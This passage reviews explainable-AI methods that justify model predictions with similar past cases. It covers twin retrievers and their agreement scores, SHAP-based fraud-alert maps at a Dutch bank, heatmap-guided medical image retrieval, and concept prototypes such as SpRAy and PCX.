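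The retrieved zeros make the error easier to understand, but they don't show that those training images caused it. The search looks for images with feature contributions similar to the query's, and the query's vector records contributions to the "0" output, so the search should return zeros whatever caused the mistake. Testing whether these zeros led to the error would require estimating what the network would have predicted if it had been trained without them.

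In the second example, the network correctly classifies a 4, and each image comes with a feature activation map, a heatmap for the hidden feature that contributed most to the prediction. The convolutional layers output a grid of positions, with activations from many pattern detectors at each. The system multiplies each detector's activation by the weight connecting it to the chosen feature, adds up the products at each position, and stretches the resulting grid over the image. For the 4, the map highlights the gap at the top, which is a sensible difference from the nearest case in another class, a 9 in which a stroke closes that gap.

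The overview's claim that the map lets people understand the primary reason for a classification "with assurance" is too strong, because the map covers only one of 128 features and shows where that feature responded but not what it responded to. People supplied the word "gap". Kenny and colleagues later acknowledged other limits, including that the maps work only for certain network designs and can't pick out several separate parts of an image. The 2019 work also didn't compare the maps with alternatives. When Kenny and colleagues later did so, by covering either the highlighted region or everything else, class activation mapping, an older method that combines all the features that lead to the predicted class, did better overall.

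### How much of the agreement is built in

Keane and colleagues treat closer agreement with the network as credible evidence that the retriever has captured how the network makes decisions. There are several reasons to doubt this, the least serious being that misclassified training cases were removed. The k-NN vote uses the recorded labels. If the network classifies a stored 6 as a 0, the case will sit among the zeros in contribution space but vote for "6", which lowers the agreement score even if the contributions are perfect. Removing such cases is a fair way to isolate the quality of the weights, but the published scores then come from a cleaner case base than a user would have. Kenny and Keane also ran both experiments with the misclassified cases left in. Agreement was lower, as they expected, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed. They could have kept these cases and still had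 a clean test by having each one vote for the class the network predicted for it.

Using the predicted class in step 3 is a bigger problem. Keane and colleagues say that weighting activations by their connections to the predicted class finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class. They present this as an advantage, and it may well be one for choosing cases. It also implies that the retriever is given part of the answer before the agreement test begins, though this is an inference from the algorithm, not their claim. The 4s and 9s above are a small example of this effect.

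Suppose a retriever ignores all the features and returns a random training case from the class that the network predicted for the query. With the misclassified cases removed, every case in that class has the matching label, so the agreement score is exactly 1.0, even though the retrieved cases could look nothing like the query. Some uses of COLE-HP may already have a similar problem. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* describes a version that takes its candidates only from the predicted class, and the agreement score would be uninformative for that version.

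The tabular results fit this account. On the three datasets with more than two classes, where COLE selects a row of weights by predicted class, mean agreement rises from 0.863 without weights to 1.000. On the four two-class datasets, where the network has a single output and there is no row to select, it rises from 0.947 to 0.983. Kenny and Keane suggested that the extra weights in a multi-class output layer help to separate the classes. This is nearly the same explanation, since those weights separate the classes only if the retriever is given the class whose weights it should use. The comparison is confounded, because two of the three multi-class datasets also had more room for improvement. The most impressive scores come from the five image tests, which all used multi-class outputs, where this problem is worst.

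The two-class results have a different weakness, although they look like better evidence. DeepLIFT's contributions add up to the difference between the network's output and its output on the reference input. If two contribution vectors with n entries are a distance d apart, the outputs can differ by at most d√n. For 30 features and a distance of 0.01, that is about 0.05. A near neighbour will therefore usually fall on the same side of the decision threshold as the query, even if the method has divided the credit badly among the features. A method that credited the entire difference to the first feature would also satisfy the sum. Its retriever would retrieve the cases with the closest outputs, and so would agree with the network almost perfectly.

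High agreement therefore can't show that the contributions are right, at least for methods of this kind. Low agreement would still be a bad sign, because the user would often see a case whose label contradicted the prediction. The score is a fairer test of global weights or the 2005 local weights, because those methods keep the raw feature values and have no access to the network's predictions for stored cases. They can raise agreement only by finding good weights.

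### A retriever that can't run without its network

Keane and colleagues describe the framework as abstracting a whole neural network into a single case-based model that mimics its predictive logic. Although the k-NN model's agreement with the network's predictions is near 1.0, it cannot replace the network, because a new query has no coordinates until the network has run on it and an attribution method has analysed the result.

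A retriever with global weights doesn't have this limitation. In *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, Ahmed and colleagues took feature weights from XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, and used them in a case-based twin to predict a quantity. The twin by itself gave the most accurate local predictions. Where that happens, there seems to be little reason to keep the black box and explain it afterwards.

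*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to turn each input into a list of coordinates, as COLE does, but a k-NN classifier on those coordinates makes the prediction. In the paper's experiments, this was as accurate as the original network, and a few training examples were enough to account for each prediction. By Keane and Kenny's definition, the method is a pipeline and not a twin system. It removes the question of whether the explanation agrees with the prediction, because the retrieved cases produced the prediction, but the coordinates are no easier to interpret.

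### Agreement with wrong predictions

Kenny and Keane state that their test is different from testing whether the system finds good explanatory cases. Keane and Kenny hold that a twin system's explanation works only if the network is reasonably accurate, the weights are faithful to it, the retrieved case has a fairly simple relationship to the query, and the user knows enough to see that relationship. Agreement measures at most the second condition. Fewer than five of the papers in their survey had adequately tested whether cases helped people understand a model.

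It is unclear whether a retriever should agree with its network as often as possible. Bayrak and Bach (2023), in *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations*, built a twin with a separate case base for each class and a separate set of SHAP weights for each case base. They measure how often the best match belongs to the class the network predicted, which is the agreement score under another name. But they want it to be roughly in proportion to the network's accuracy, and they count a large departure in either direction as a fault. On wine-quality data, their retriever agreed with 1,930 of 1,950 predictions by a network that was right about 77% of the time, so it must have supplied supporting cases for more than 400 wrong predictions. That result is nearly perfect by Kenny and Keane's measure, but by Bayrak and Bach's it is worse than the result on another of their datasets,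 where agreement was only 70% but the network's accuracy was 58%.

Each standard suits a different purpose. A retriever meant to show what the network is doing ought to return cases that match the network's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Someone deciding whether to accept a prediction would sometimes be better served by a case with a different label, as a warning. The Korean system from 2000 gave that kind of warning when it withheld its answer because the network and the k-NN search disagreed, but a twin with an agreement score of 0.999 can almost never give one.

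This matters because a well-matched case can make an error look better than it is. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) found that people rated a network's mistakes as more correct when they saw cases from a twin system. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) found that people shown cases from the same kind of retriever had more trouble judging predictions about numerals in a script they couldn't read. The feature-guided method above also takes its cases from the predicted class, so the agreement score can't distinguish it from the version of COLE-HP that does the same. Yet people were better at spotting errors with its cases, which were further from the query and more typical of the class.

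## Fraud alerts at a Dutch bank: matching cases by their SHAP values

A bank's fraud model raises an alert when it classifies a transaction as fraudulent, and an analyst must decide whether the alert is right. Weerts and colleagues built a system to help with this decision and tried it out at Rabobank, a large Dutch bank. For each alert, the system retrieves past transactions with similar SHAP values and shows which of them turned out to be fraud.

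Most explanations are meant to tell the user why the model made its prediction, but fraud analysts mainly need to know whether they can trust the prediction. An analyst may understand that the model flagged a payment because it was large and went to a new recipient, yet not know how often such payments are fraudulent. Weerts and colleagues call a prediction trustworthy if it agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier using the same features. Nobody can build that classifier in practice, so they instead tried to measure how much the system would help with alerts.

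Misclassified cases, which Kenny and Keane removed for their main tests, are among the most useful in the case base for this purpose. If the model has raised several false alarms for the same reasons as a new alert, there is good reason to doubt the new alert.

### SHAP scores without similar cases

The system followed a disappointing result in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), which tested whether SHAP scores alone help people tell true alarms from false ones. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten people whom a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, had classified as earning over $50,000 a year. The students answered once after seeing each person's five features and the model's confidence, and again after seeing the SHAP scores. Accuracy was 59% before the scores and 61% after, and the experiment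 had enough answers to rule out a difference of five percentage points or more.

A second experiment gave 57 people, mostly graduate students, predictions about school mathematics grades based on 13 features. SHAP scores again made no significant difference to accuracy, though the test was so small that it could have missed a moderate effect. The scores did change what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people with SHAP scores mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 people without the scores.

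When the undergraduates wrote about their reasoning afterwards, they mostly cited the feature values and the model's confidence. Some groups also cited the true class of a similar person, which is the kind of evidence the fraud system provides.

### A map of past transactions

The case base holds transactions whose true class the bank knows. The system finds the k transactions closest to the alert and plots them around it on a two-dimensional map. The colour of each point shows whether the transaction was fraudulent. The analyst chooses k with a slider.

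The system positions the points by multidimensional scaling, which looks for an arrangement on a flat surface that matches the distances between every pair of cases as closely as possible. The match is usually approximate. For example, four cases that are all the same distance apart can sit at the corners of a pyramid, but no flat arrangement keeps all six distances equal.

Retrieval and the map can each use any of the four distances from the background section. SHAP distance is particularly useful for judging alerts because, as with DeepLIFT contributions, near neighbours usually have similar scores. An alert's neighbours will therefore mostly be transactions that the model also classifies as fraud, and the innocent ones among them are false alarms. With raw feature values, an innocent neighbour could instead be a payment that the model rightly let through, like the $9,900 one in the earlier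 example, and its outcome is weaker evidence of how reliable the model's alerts are.

An alternative is to reduce all this to one number, such as the trust score proposed in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018). The score divides the query's distance to the nearest class that the model didn't predict by its distance to the predicted class. In the paper's tests, a high score was a better sign of a correct prediction than the classifier's own confidence. Weerts and colleagues object that users can't check a single number against their knowledge of the field, and that the trust score is hard for a novice to interpret because it has no fixed scale. On a map, an analyst can at least see whether the evidence comes from a tight group of neighbours or a few scattered ones.

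The colours are only as reliable as the labels. In money laundering, investigators never establish the true class of many transactions, so Weerts and colleagues recommend giving unverified cases their own colour. They also suggest marking or filtering out older transactions, because fraud schemes change.

### A simulated analyst with a fixed rule

Weerts and colleagues tested the map on a simulated analyst, a formula that stands in for a person's judgement. They split each dataset into a training set, a test set and a "production" set representing transactions that arrive later. They trained a random forest on the training set and put the training and test sets in the case base. They treated every production case that the forest classified as positive as an alert.

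The simulated analyst's confidence that an alert is genuine is the share of positive cases among its k neighbours, with closer neighbours counting for more:

c = Σⱼ (yⱼ / dⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ (1 / dⱼ)

Here yⱼ is 1 if neighbour j was really positive and 0 if not, and dⱼ is its distance from the alert. Suppose an alert has one fraudulent neighbour at distance 0.1 and two innocent ones at 0.2 and 0.4. Their weights are 10, 5 and 2.5, so the confidence is 10/17.5, or 0.57. With equal weights, it would be one third.

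They then ranked the alerts by this confidence and used mean average precision to compare the ranking with one based on the forest's own confidence. This measure is calculated by finding, at each real fraud in the ranking, the share of alerts up to that point that were real, and then averaging those shares. If two frauds are in first and third place, the shares are 1 and 2/3, which average to 0.83. A ranking with both frauds at the top gets 1.

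| Dataset | Simulated analyst compared with the model's confidence | Best distance |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income over $50,000) | Worse on average, better only for a narrow range of k | SHAP for retrieval and map |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | Mostly better, typically from about 20 neighbours | SHAP for retrieval and map |
| Churn (customers who leave) | Mostly better | Raw values or the query's own weights for retrieval, the query's own weights for the map |
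| The bank's fraud data | Mostly better, typically from about 20 neighbours | SHAP for retrieval and map |

On the Phoneme and fraud data, retrieving by SHAP distance gave top results whichever distance the map used. Ignoring the distances on the map gave the worst results on every dataset, so a plain count of fraudulent and innocent neighbours would discard useful information. Weerts and colleagues don't know why retrieving by SHAP distance didn't give the best results on Churn.

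The simulated analyst is a k-NN classifier. Its success on three datasets suggests that the outcomes of similar cases contain information that the model's confidence lacks, but it doesn't show that people would get this information from a map. A bank could use the formula to reorder its alerts without showing anyone the neighbours.

Part of the gain may come from extra data. The case base included the test set, so the simulated analyst used labelled cases that the forest hadn't been trained on. A forest retrained on both sets would have been a fairer baseline. The comparison between distances doesn't have this problem, because all the distances were tested on the same case base, but it does depend on the range of k. The published averages cover values of k from 1 to 500, so about four-fifths of each average comes from maps with more than 100 neighbours, probably more than most analysts would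 want to look at.

Weerts and colleagues take the need for about 20 neighbours as a sign that a single similar case, which is what Nugent and Cunningham's system showed, may not be enough evidence. This is plausible. If half of all similar alerts were false, a single neighbour would be equally likely to be a false alarm or a real case, while the share of false alarms among 20 would typically be within about 11 percentage points of 50%. But the measure also puts small values of k at a disadvantage. With one neighbour, the simulated analyst's confidence can only be 0 or 1, so it can't rank alerts that have the same value.

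A real analyst would also see the model's confidence, which the formula ignores and which the undergraduates in the earlier study relied on heavily. All four models were random forests, so it is unclear whether SHAP distance would do as well with other kinds of model.

### Four analysts at Rabobank

Four Rabobank fraud analysts tried the system in individual sessions while thinking aloud. Their dashboard showed the model's confidence, a bar chart of the alert's SHAP values and the map. Afterwards they rated the system's usefulness 5.64 out of 7 on average (standard deviation 1.2). Weerts and colleagues label the other average, 5.96 (standard deviation 0.9), "perceived utility", but it appears to be for ease of use, the questionnaire's second scale.

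The analysts' comments indicated that the map visualized intuitions they already had about which fraud-detection rules to trust. Weerts and colleagues therefore expect it to help most with alerts where analysts don't yet have such intuitions, for example after the bank retrains its model. That is a reasonable guess, but the comments also suggest that experienced analysts learned little from the map about familiar alerts.

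Four people are too few for the averages to mean much. The ratings also apply to the whole dashboard, and the analysts had no version without the map to compare it with. The sessions did not measure whether the analysts' decisions improved.

### What happened when researchers measured decisions

Later experiments with professional fraud analysts give more reason to be wary of ratings. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts reviewed real online purchases, half of them fraudulent. They were right 62% of the time when they saw only the transaction data and 51% when they also saw the model's score. When feature attributions were added to the score, they were right 57% to 60% of the time, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

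In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions, with the same three analysts and new transactions from the same retailer. They kept fraud at its actual rate of 15% and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Their main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, which accounts for each transaction's value and the different costs of missing a fraud and blocking an honest customer. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, which highlighted either random features or irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an IP address. The analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each condition.

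| Shown with the transaction data | Revenue lost | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Model's score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for trees | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

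The real explanations did not significantly change lost revenue compared with the score alone. Analysts were significantly slower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter, although the order of the conditions may explain part of this. SHAP was the first explanation they saw and the fake ones were the last, by which time they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. Yet with real explanations, analysts said they were sure of their decision over ten percentage points more often than with the score alone.

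A newer and larger study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It compared eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The tasks included card fraud, credit and maternal health. No version reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Explanations that make people more confident but not more accurate could do harm in fraud review, where the analyst is supposed to catch the model's mistakes.

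*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month in which three analysts received explanations written by a language model with their alerts about money mules (people who move stolen money through their accounts). The analysts said the explanations reduced their mental effort. The share of useful alerts was 89%, compared with 61% under the old rule-based system, but the detection model had also changed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the explanations.

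Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, compared simulated analysts with real ones. They trained random forests to detect fraud from the same information that Amarasinghe's analysts had received. The forests, like the analysts, did no significantly better with any explanation than with the score alone. But they predicted the analysts' decisions on individual transactions only modestly well, and no better than the fraud model's score did. Since both groups showed no benefit from explanations, their agreement gives little assurance that a benefit found in simulation, such as the one for SHAP distance, would appear with real analysts.

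None of these experiments retrieved similar past cases, so their negative results apply to feature scores and not directly to the map. In interviews, Amarasinghe's analysts asked for more context for the scores, such as how the highlighted features align with past decisions. The map comes close to this by showing the outcomes of transactions with similar feature contributions. To test it properly, researchers could add it to Amarasinghe and colleagues' design, along with a fake map of randomly chosen past alerts. Random alerts would still show analysts how often the model is wrong overall, so only an improvement over the fake map would show that matching by SHAP values had helped.

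## Image classifiers: matching heatmaps and matching learned concepts

The bank's system can subtract one transaction's SHAP values from another's because each position in the list has a fixed meaning. In a heatmap, the same position can show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, so two images can get the same class for the same reason even if their heatmaps highlight entirely different positions.

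A constructed example with three four-cell images shows how badly a direct comparison of heatmaps can fail. The model classifies all three images as "dog", and each heatmap adds up to the class score of 1.

| Image | Heatmap | Distance from the query's heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Query: a dog at the far left | (1, 0, 0, 0) | |
| Case A: the same dog at the far right | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Case B: a lawn, with evidence spread evenly over the grass | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.87 |

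The search returns case B, which the model classified as a dog because of the grass. Kenny and Keane avoided such matches by comparing contributions in a fully connected hidden layer. Other researchers have trained a second network to compare the heatmaps, sorted shrunken heatmaps into groups, or added up each pattern detector's contributions over the whole image.

### X-ray retrieval with a network trained on heatmaps

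Radiologists who are unsure about a scan often search a database for similar cases. Silva, Pöllinger and colleagues (2020) set out to automate this search in *Interpretability-Guided Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval*. General image retrieval compares everything in a scan, but the signs of a disease usually occupy a small part of it. Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) give an example with fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*. A radiologist ranked ten stored scans by how similar their disease and severity were to the query's, and the scan that looked most like the query overall came last.

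Their method uses the heatmap to choose the case:

1. Train a convolutional network to recognise the condition from X-rays.
2. Calculate a heatmap for every X-ray with Deep Taylor decomposition, a close relative of LRP.
3. Train a second network of the same design to recognise the condition from the heatmaps alone.
4. Run the second network on the heatmaps of the query and the stored scans, and record the 1,024 activations in its last hidden layer.
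5. Return the stored scans whose activations are closest to the query's.

If S(x) is the first network's heatmap for scan x, and F is the list of activations in the second network, the distance is

d(x, q) = ‖F(S(x)) − F(S(q))‖

The second network makes the comparison tolerant of differences in position. Its convolutional layers apply the same pattern detectors everywhere, and its training data included slightly shifted and rotated copies. A patch of relevance that sits a little lower in one scan can therefore produce almost the same activations. The network learns this tolerance, so it may not hold for large shifts.

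The 2020 paper reported that this method matched an experienced radiologist's judgement of similarity more closely than existing retrieval methods did. The 2022 paper tested it on a larger public collection, with 61,203 training scans for pleural effusion and 18,226 for pneumonia. Silva and colleagues compared it with three alternatives: a standard formula for image similarity, the last hidden layer of the ordinary network, and a network with an attention mechanism, which learns which parts of the image to emphasise. Their main radiologist ranked ten stored scans for each of ten effusion queries and five pneumonia queries. Two other radiologists ranked the same scans for each condition.

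The measure of agreement, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives most credit for getting the top of the ranking right. It starts from

DCG = Σᵢ (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

where i is a scan's place in the system's ranking, and relᵢ runs from 5.5 for the scan the main radiologist considered most similar down to 1 for the least similar. Dividing by the DCG of the radiologist's own ranking gives a score with a maximum of 1.

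The heatmap network did best on both conditions, and its scores were within the range of the other radiologists'. The attention network came a close second on effusion but did worse than the ordinary network on pneumonia. The heatmap network scored above 0.88 for four of the five pneumonia queries. With these relevance values, a random ranking of ten scans scores 0.70 on average and the exact reverse of the radiologist's ranking scores 0.51, so 0.88 is only about three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

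The comparison may also be slightly biased toward the heatmap method. Silva and colleagues chose Deep Taylor partly because its heatmaps came closest to what their radiologist considered relevant, and the same radiologist probably supplied the rankings.

The method has a further weakness as an explanation of the first network, because the neighbours come from the second network, which is a different classifier. The second network's F1 score on effusion was 0.862, compared with 0.790 for the first, so the two must disagree on some scans. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are right with the share of real cases it finds.) The second network is needed, because retrieval got worse when the researchers passed the heatmaps through the first network without retraining it. This weakness matters if someone presents the retrieved patients as the reason for the first network's prediction,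 but it matters little to a radiologist who just wants to see comparable patients, which was the system's purpose.

### Adding the picture back for skin lesions

A heatmap records where the evidence was and how strong, but not what it looked like. That loses too much in dermatology, where colour is important. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (2023) therefore keeps the photograph and adds the heatmap as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. In a test on a public set of 10,015 images of seven kinds of lesion, the nearest retrieved image had the right diagnosis 84% of the time, averaged over the classes, compared with 77% for ordinary retrieval.

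Almost all of that gain comes from dermatofibroma, a benign growth, for which precision rose from 55% to 100%. This class makes up 1% of the data, or about ten test images. The evidence is much stronger with nine retrieved images per query, where average precision rose from 63% to 81% and every class improved. Some of the gain may still have come from extra training, since only the heatmap version had a second round.

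Nine dermatologists, eight of them residents, then diagnosed 100 images each. They were right 62% of the time unaided and 84% a day later, when they also saw six retrieved images labeled with diagnoses. Choosing the most common diagnosis among the six would have been right 89% of the time, so the labels alone could account for the improvement. The dermatologists didn't see the heatmaps, and nobody saw cases from ordinary retrieval for comparison.

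### Maps drawn after the search

Other systems use heatmaps only after they have found a case. They retrieve images by ordinary similarity and then draw a map of what made the two images similar. Dong, Collins and Hoogs (2019), in *Explainability for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, do this by covering one region of the retrieved image at a time. If s(q, x) is the match score between the query and the retrieved image, the importance of region r is

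m(r) = s(q, x) − s(q, x with r covered)

*X-MIR* (2022) compared three ways of drawing such maps, based on covering regions of the image, on attention and on activations. It used chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic and photographs of skin lesions. Its supplement also includes maps for a network with random weights, which is a useful check because a map that looks the same for trained and untrained networks can't be showing what the network has learned.

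*CheXtriev* (Akash, Tadanki and Sivaswamy, 2024) divides a chest X-ray into 18 anatomical regions, such as the outline of the heart and the upper zone of each lung, and gives the network a learned marker for each region. The network combines the regions into one list of coordinates for the search. The markers show which features come from the heart wherever it lies in the picture, which is another way to deal with position. Averaged over nine findings, average precision for the top five results was 55.1%, compared with 49.0% for a search using an ordinary network's features. For heart failure, one of the rarer findings, it was 28.8%, compared with 14.8%.

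CheXtriev explains a match by covering each anatomical part of the retrieved scan in turn. For a query with an enlarged heart, the first three retrieved scans also showed enlarged hearts, and the resulting maps highlighted the heart. The fourth was a wrong match, and its map was spread across the lungs. A radiologist could treat a diffuse map as a warning, although one example isn't enough to tell how often the warning would be right.

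This kind of map explains why the search retrieved a scan, not why the classifier made its prediction. CheXtriev's coordinates describe nine findings at once, so two scans may match mainly because both hearts are enlarged, even when the radiologist is asking about a pneumonia prediction. The map would correctly highlight the heart, but a radiologist could mistake that for the reason for the pneumonia prediction. Silva's method is less prone to this problem because it trains a separate network for each condition.

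### Showing one patient's image to another

A retrieved scan shows the user another patient's medical data, which a list of feature scores does not. Silva and colleagues say that anonymising retrieved cases is extremely important where personal characteristics are visible, especially in teaching, when the viewers may not be authorised to see them. *Mind the gap*, an article on image retrieval in radiology, lists teaching among the main clinical applications.

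The problem is worst when the patient's body is recognisable. In *Deep Aesthetic Assessment and Retrieval of Breast Cancer Treatment Outcomes*, Silva, Carvalho and colleagues (2022) used 143 photographs of women who had had breast-conserving treatment. Their network assesses the aesthetic result and retrieves similar past results, which could help future patients form realistic expectations. They plan to replace each retrieved photograph with a generated one that keeps the surgical outcome but has the new patient's physical characteristics.

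This would protect the earlier patient, but the image would no longer show the new patient something that happened. Nugent and Cunningham valued past cases as real evidence, and the altered image would lose some of that value. The alteration could also remove whatever the model responded to. A designer could check this by running the model on the altered image and comparing the contributions with the original's.

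### Sorting horse photographs by their heatmaps

A handful of retrieved cases can't show how often a model relies on a particular reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines the reasons for a model's classifications across a whole dataset. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

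One of their models was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear model. They trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. On horses it did about as well as a neural network, with an average precision of 80.5% against 81.6%. But LRP heatmaps showed that it often relied on a copyright notice in the lower left corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers cut the notice out of a horse photograph, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse.

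They had found this by looking at individual heatmaps, which is slow. Their method for doing it at scale, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), has four main steps:

1. Calculate an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps and looks for sets with many links inside and few between them.
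4. Use the eigenvalues of the network of links to decide how many groups stand out, and inspect those groups.

The eigenvalues are numbers calculated from the matrix that records the links. In the simplest version, each completely separate group adds one eigenvalue of zero. If three heatmaps are all linked to one another and two more are linked only to each other, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. The jump after the second zero indicates two groups. Real groups have some links between them, so the first few eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the analyst looks for a large jump.

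SpRAy found four groups of photographs in the horse class. The model recognised one group by the horse and rider, and another by hurdles and similar surroundings. It recognised the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, by the copyright notice. A person would consider these the same reason, but SpRAy probably separated them because squeezing tall and wide pictures into the same shape changes the position and proportions of the notice.

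Shrinking the heatmaps helps only with small shifts. In the four-cell example, merging neighbouring cells turns the three heatmaps into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the lawn's heatmap is still closer to the query's than the other dog's is. Merging all the cells into one removes the effect of position, but it also removes every other difference between the three heatmaps.

A search for similar heatmaps may need to give position some weight if the model treats parts of the image differently. The Fisher vector classifier divided the image into areas and kept a separate set of features for each, so a notice at the top of a photograph might not have counted as evidence for a horse. A search that ignored position entirely could match images that such a model would not treat alike. The amount of shift allowed between two heatmaps that count as the same reason should therefore depend on the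 model.

SpRAy also revealed that the neural network for the same 20 classes had learned to use a blank border as evidence for an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network took only square images, so they had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the edge, which in a photograph of an aeroplane are usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding had a strong effect on the network's output. This is better evidence than the group of heatmaps alone because it tests directly whether the border mattered.

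SpRAy was designed for auditing a dataset, but its groups could also supply examples to retrieve. If a query fell into one of the copyright groups, the user could see several other members with their heatmaps. A single neighbour would be easier to misread, because two photographs of horses with the same copyright notice seem to match on the horse. A person still has to recognise what a group has in common, and the heatmaps show only locations.

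### One total for each pattern detector

The pattern detectors in a convolutional layer are called channels. LRP can stop at such a layer on its way back from the output and give a relevance score to each channel at each position. Adding up a channel's scores over all positions p gives one number for the whole image:

ν_c(x) = Σ_p R_{c,p}(x)

These totals form a contribution vector in which each entry has a fixed meaning, as in a table of transactions. Suppose the model in the four-cell example has one channel for dogs and one for grass. Both dog pictures then have the vector (1, 0), and the lawn has (0, 1). The second dog picture is at distance 0 from the query and the lawn is at distance 1.41, so the search correctly returns the second dog picture.

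The totals are useful only to someone who knows what each channel responds to. Concept relevance propagation, introduced by Achtibat and colleagues in 2023, produces a separate heatmap for a chosen channel by continuing the backward pass from that channel alone. It also collects the images and regions in which the channel was most relevant, so that the user can see what they share. The user might decide that one channel detects feathers and another detects water. Researchers in this area call such a channel a concept, although the user chooses its label, such as "feathers".

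Selecting reference images by relevance finds photographs in which a channel's response contributed to the output. Selecting them by activation can also return thousands of photographs in which the channel responds strongly to water, even though water makes no difference to the class.

### Typical reasons for a class, and images that have none of them

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use these vectors to summarise how a network recognises each class. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), starts by calculating the vector ν for every training image of a class. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the vectors as a few clouds of points:

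p_k(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ · N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Here k is the class, μᵢ is the centre of cloud i, the matrix Σᵢ describes the cloud's tilt and its width in each direction, and λᵢ is the cloud's share of the images. Each centre is a prototype, meaning a typical combination of concepts. The centre is an average that usually doesn't match any real image, so PCX shows the training image nearest to it. For flamingos, one centre might represent birds standing in water and another close-ups.

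For a new image, PCX finds the cloud that makes its vector most likely. It then subtracts the centre,

Δ = ν − μᵢ

to show which concepts the network used more or less than usual. In the paper's flamingo example, the network relied more than usual on water and less than usual on red. A nearest-neighbour search could also show such differences, but only relative to one retrieved photograph, which may have peculiarities of its own.

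PCX uses log p_k(ν) to measure how ordinary an image is and flags the image if the value is too low. Unlike straight-line distance, this measure accounts for the widths of the clouds. If the contribution of water varies among flamingo photographs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that of red with a standard deviation of 0.02, a difference of 0.1 is only half a standard deviation for water but five for red.

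Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance was worth calculating, using groups of eight related animal classes, such as various species of cat. They fitted one centre to each class and measured how often a new image was assigned to the right centre. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They also measured how well the method separated members of the eight classes from other animals in the same family, using the AUC, a score on which guessing gives 50%.

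| | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right centre, relevance | 56.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| Right centre, average activation | 24.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Detecting other animals, relevance | 70.9% | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| Detecting other animals, average activation | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.2% |

Some of these large gains may have the same source as COLE's near-perfect agreement scores. LRP must start from the output for a particular class. If that was the class the network predicted, the relevance vectors contained a hint about the answer that the activations lacked. Another of the paper's tests avoids this problem. It switches off the channels that matter most to the nearest prototype and measures how far the class score falls. Relevance did better here too, but only slightly (12.2 against 11.1 for VGG-16 and 14.2 against 13.1 for ResNet-18).

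PCX was also good at flagging images from unrelated datasets. With networks trained on 200 bird species, its average AUC was 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for the network's own confidence and 87.4% for the energy score, an established method based on the network's outputs. Two very poor results with EfficientNet lowered the energy score's average. The energy score did slightly better than PCX on two other datasets, including ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes.

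### When the typical reason is a bad one

An image close to a prototype is typical for the network, but the prediction may still be unsound. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark over the whole picture. A carton image with the watermark would pass as typical, and one without it could look unusual. Dreyer and colleagues say that PCX can validate new predictions automatically once someone has examined the prototypes, and that examination is essential.

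The researchers found many problems in the training data by examining the prototypes. Some photographs in the class "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, showed tigers. The "carton" class had a group of photographs of cats sitting in cartons, so the network used cat features as evidence for a carton. This group initially appeared as a cluster of outliers and got its own prototype only when the researchers allowed more prototypes.

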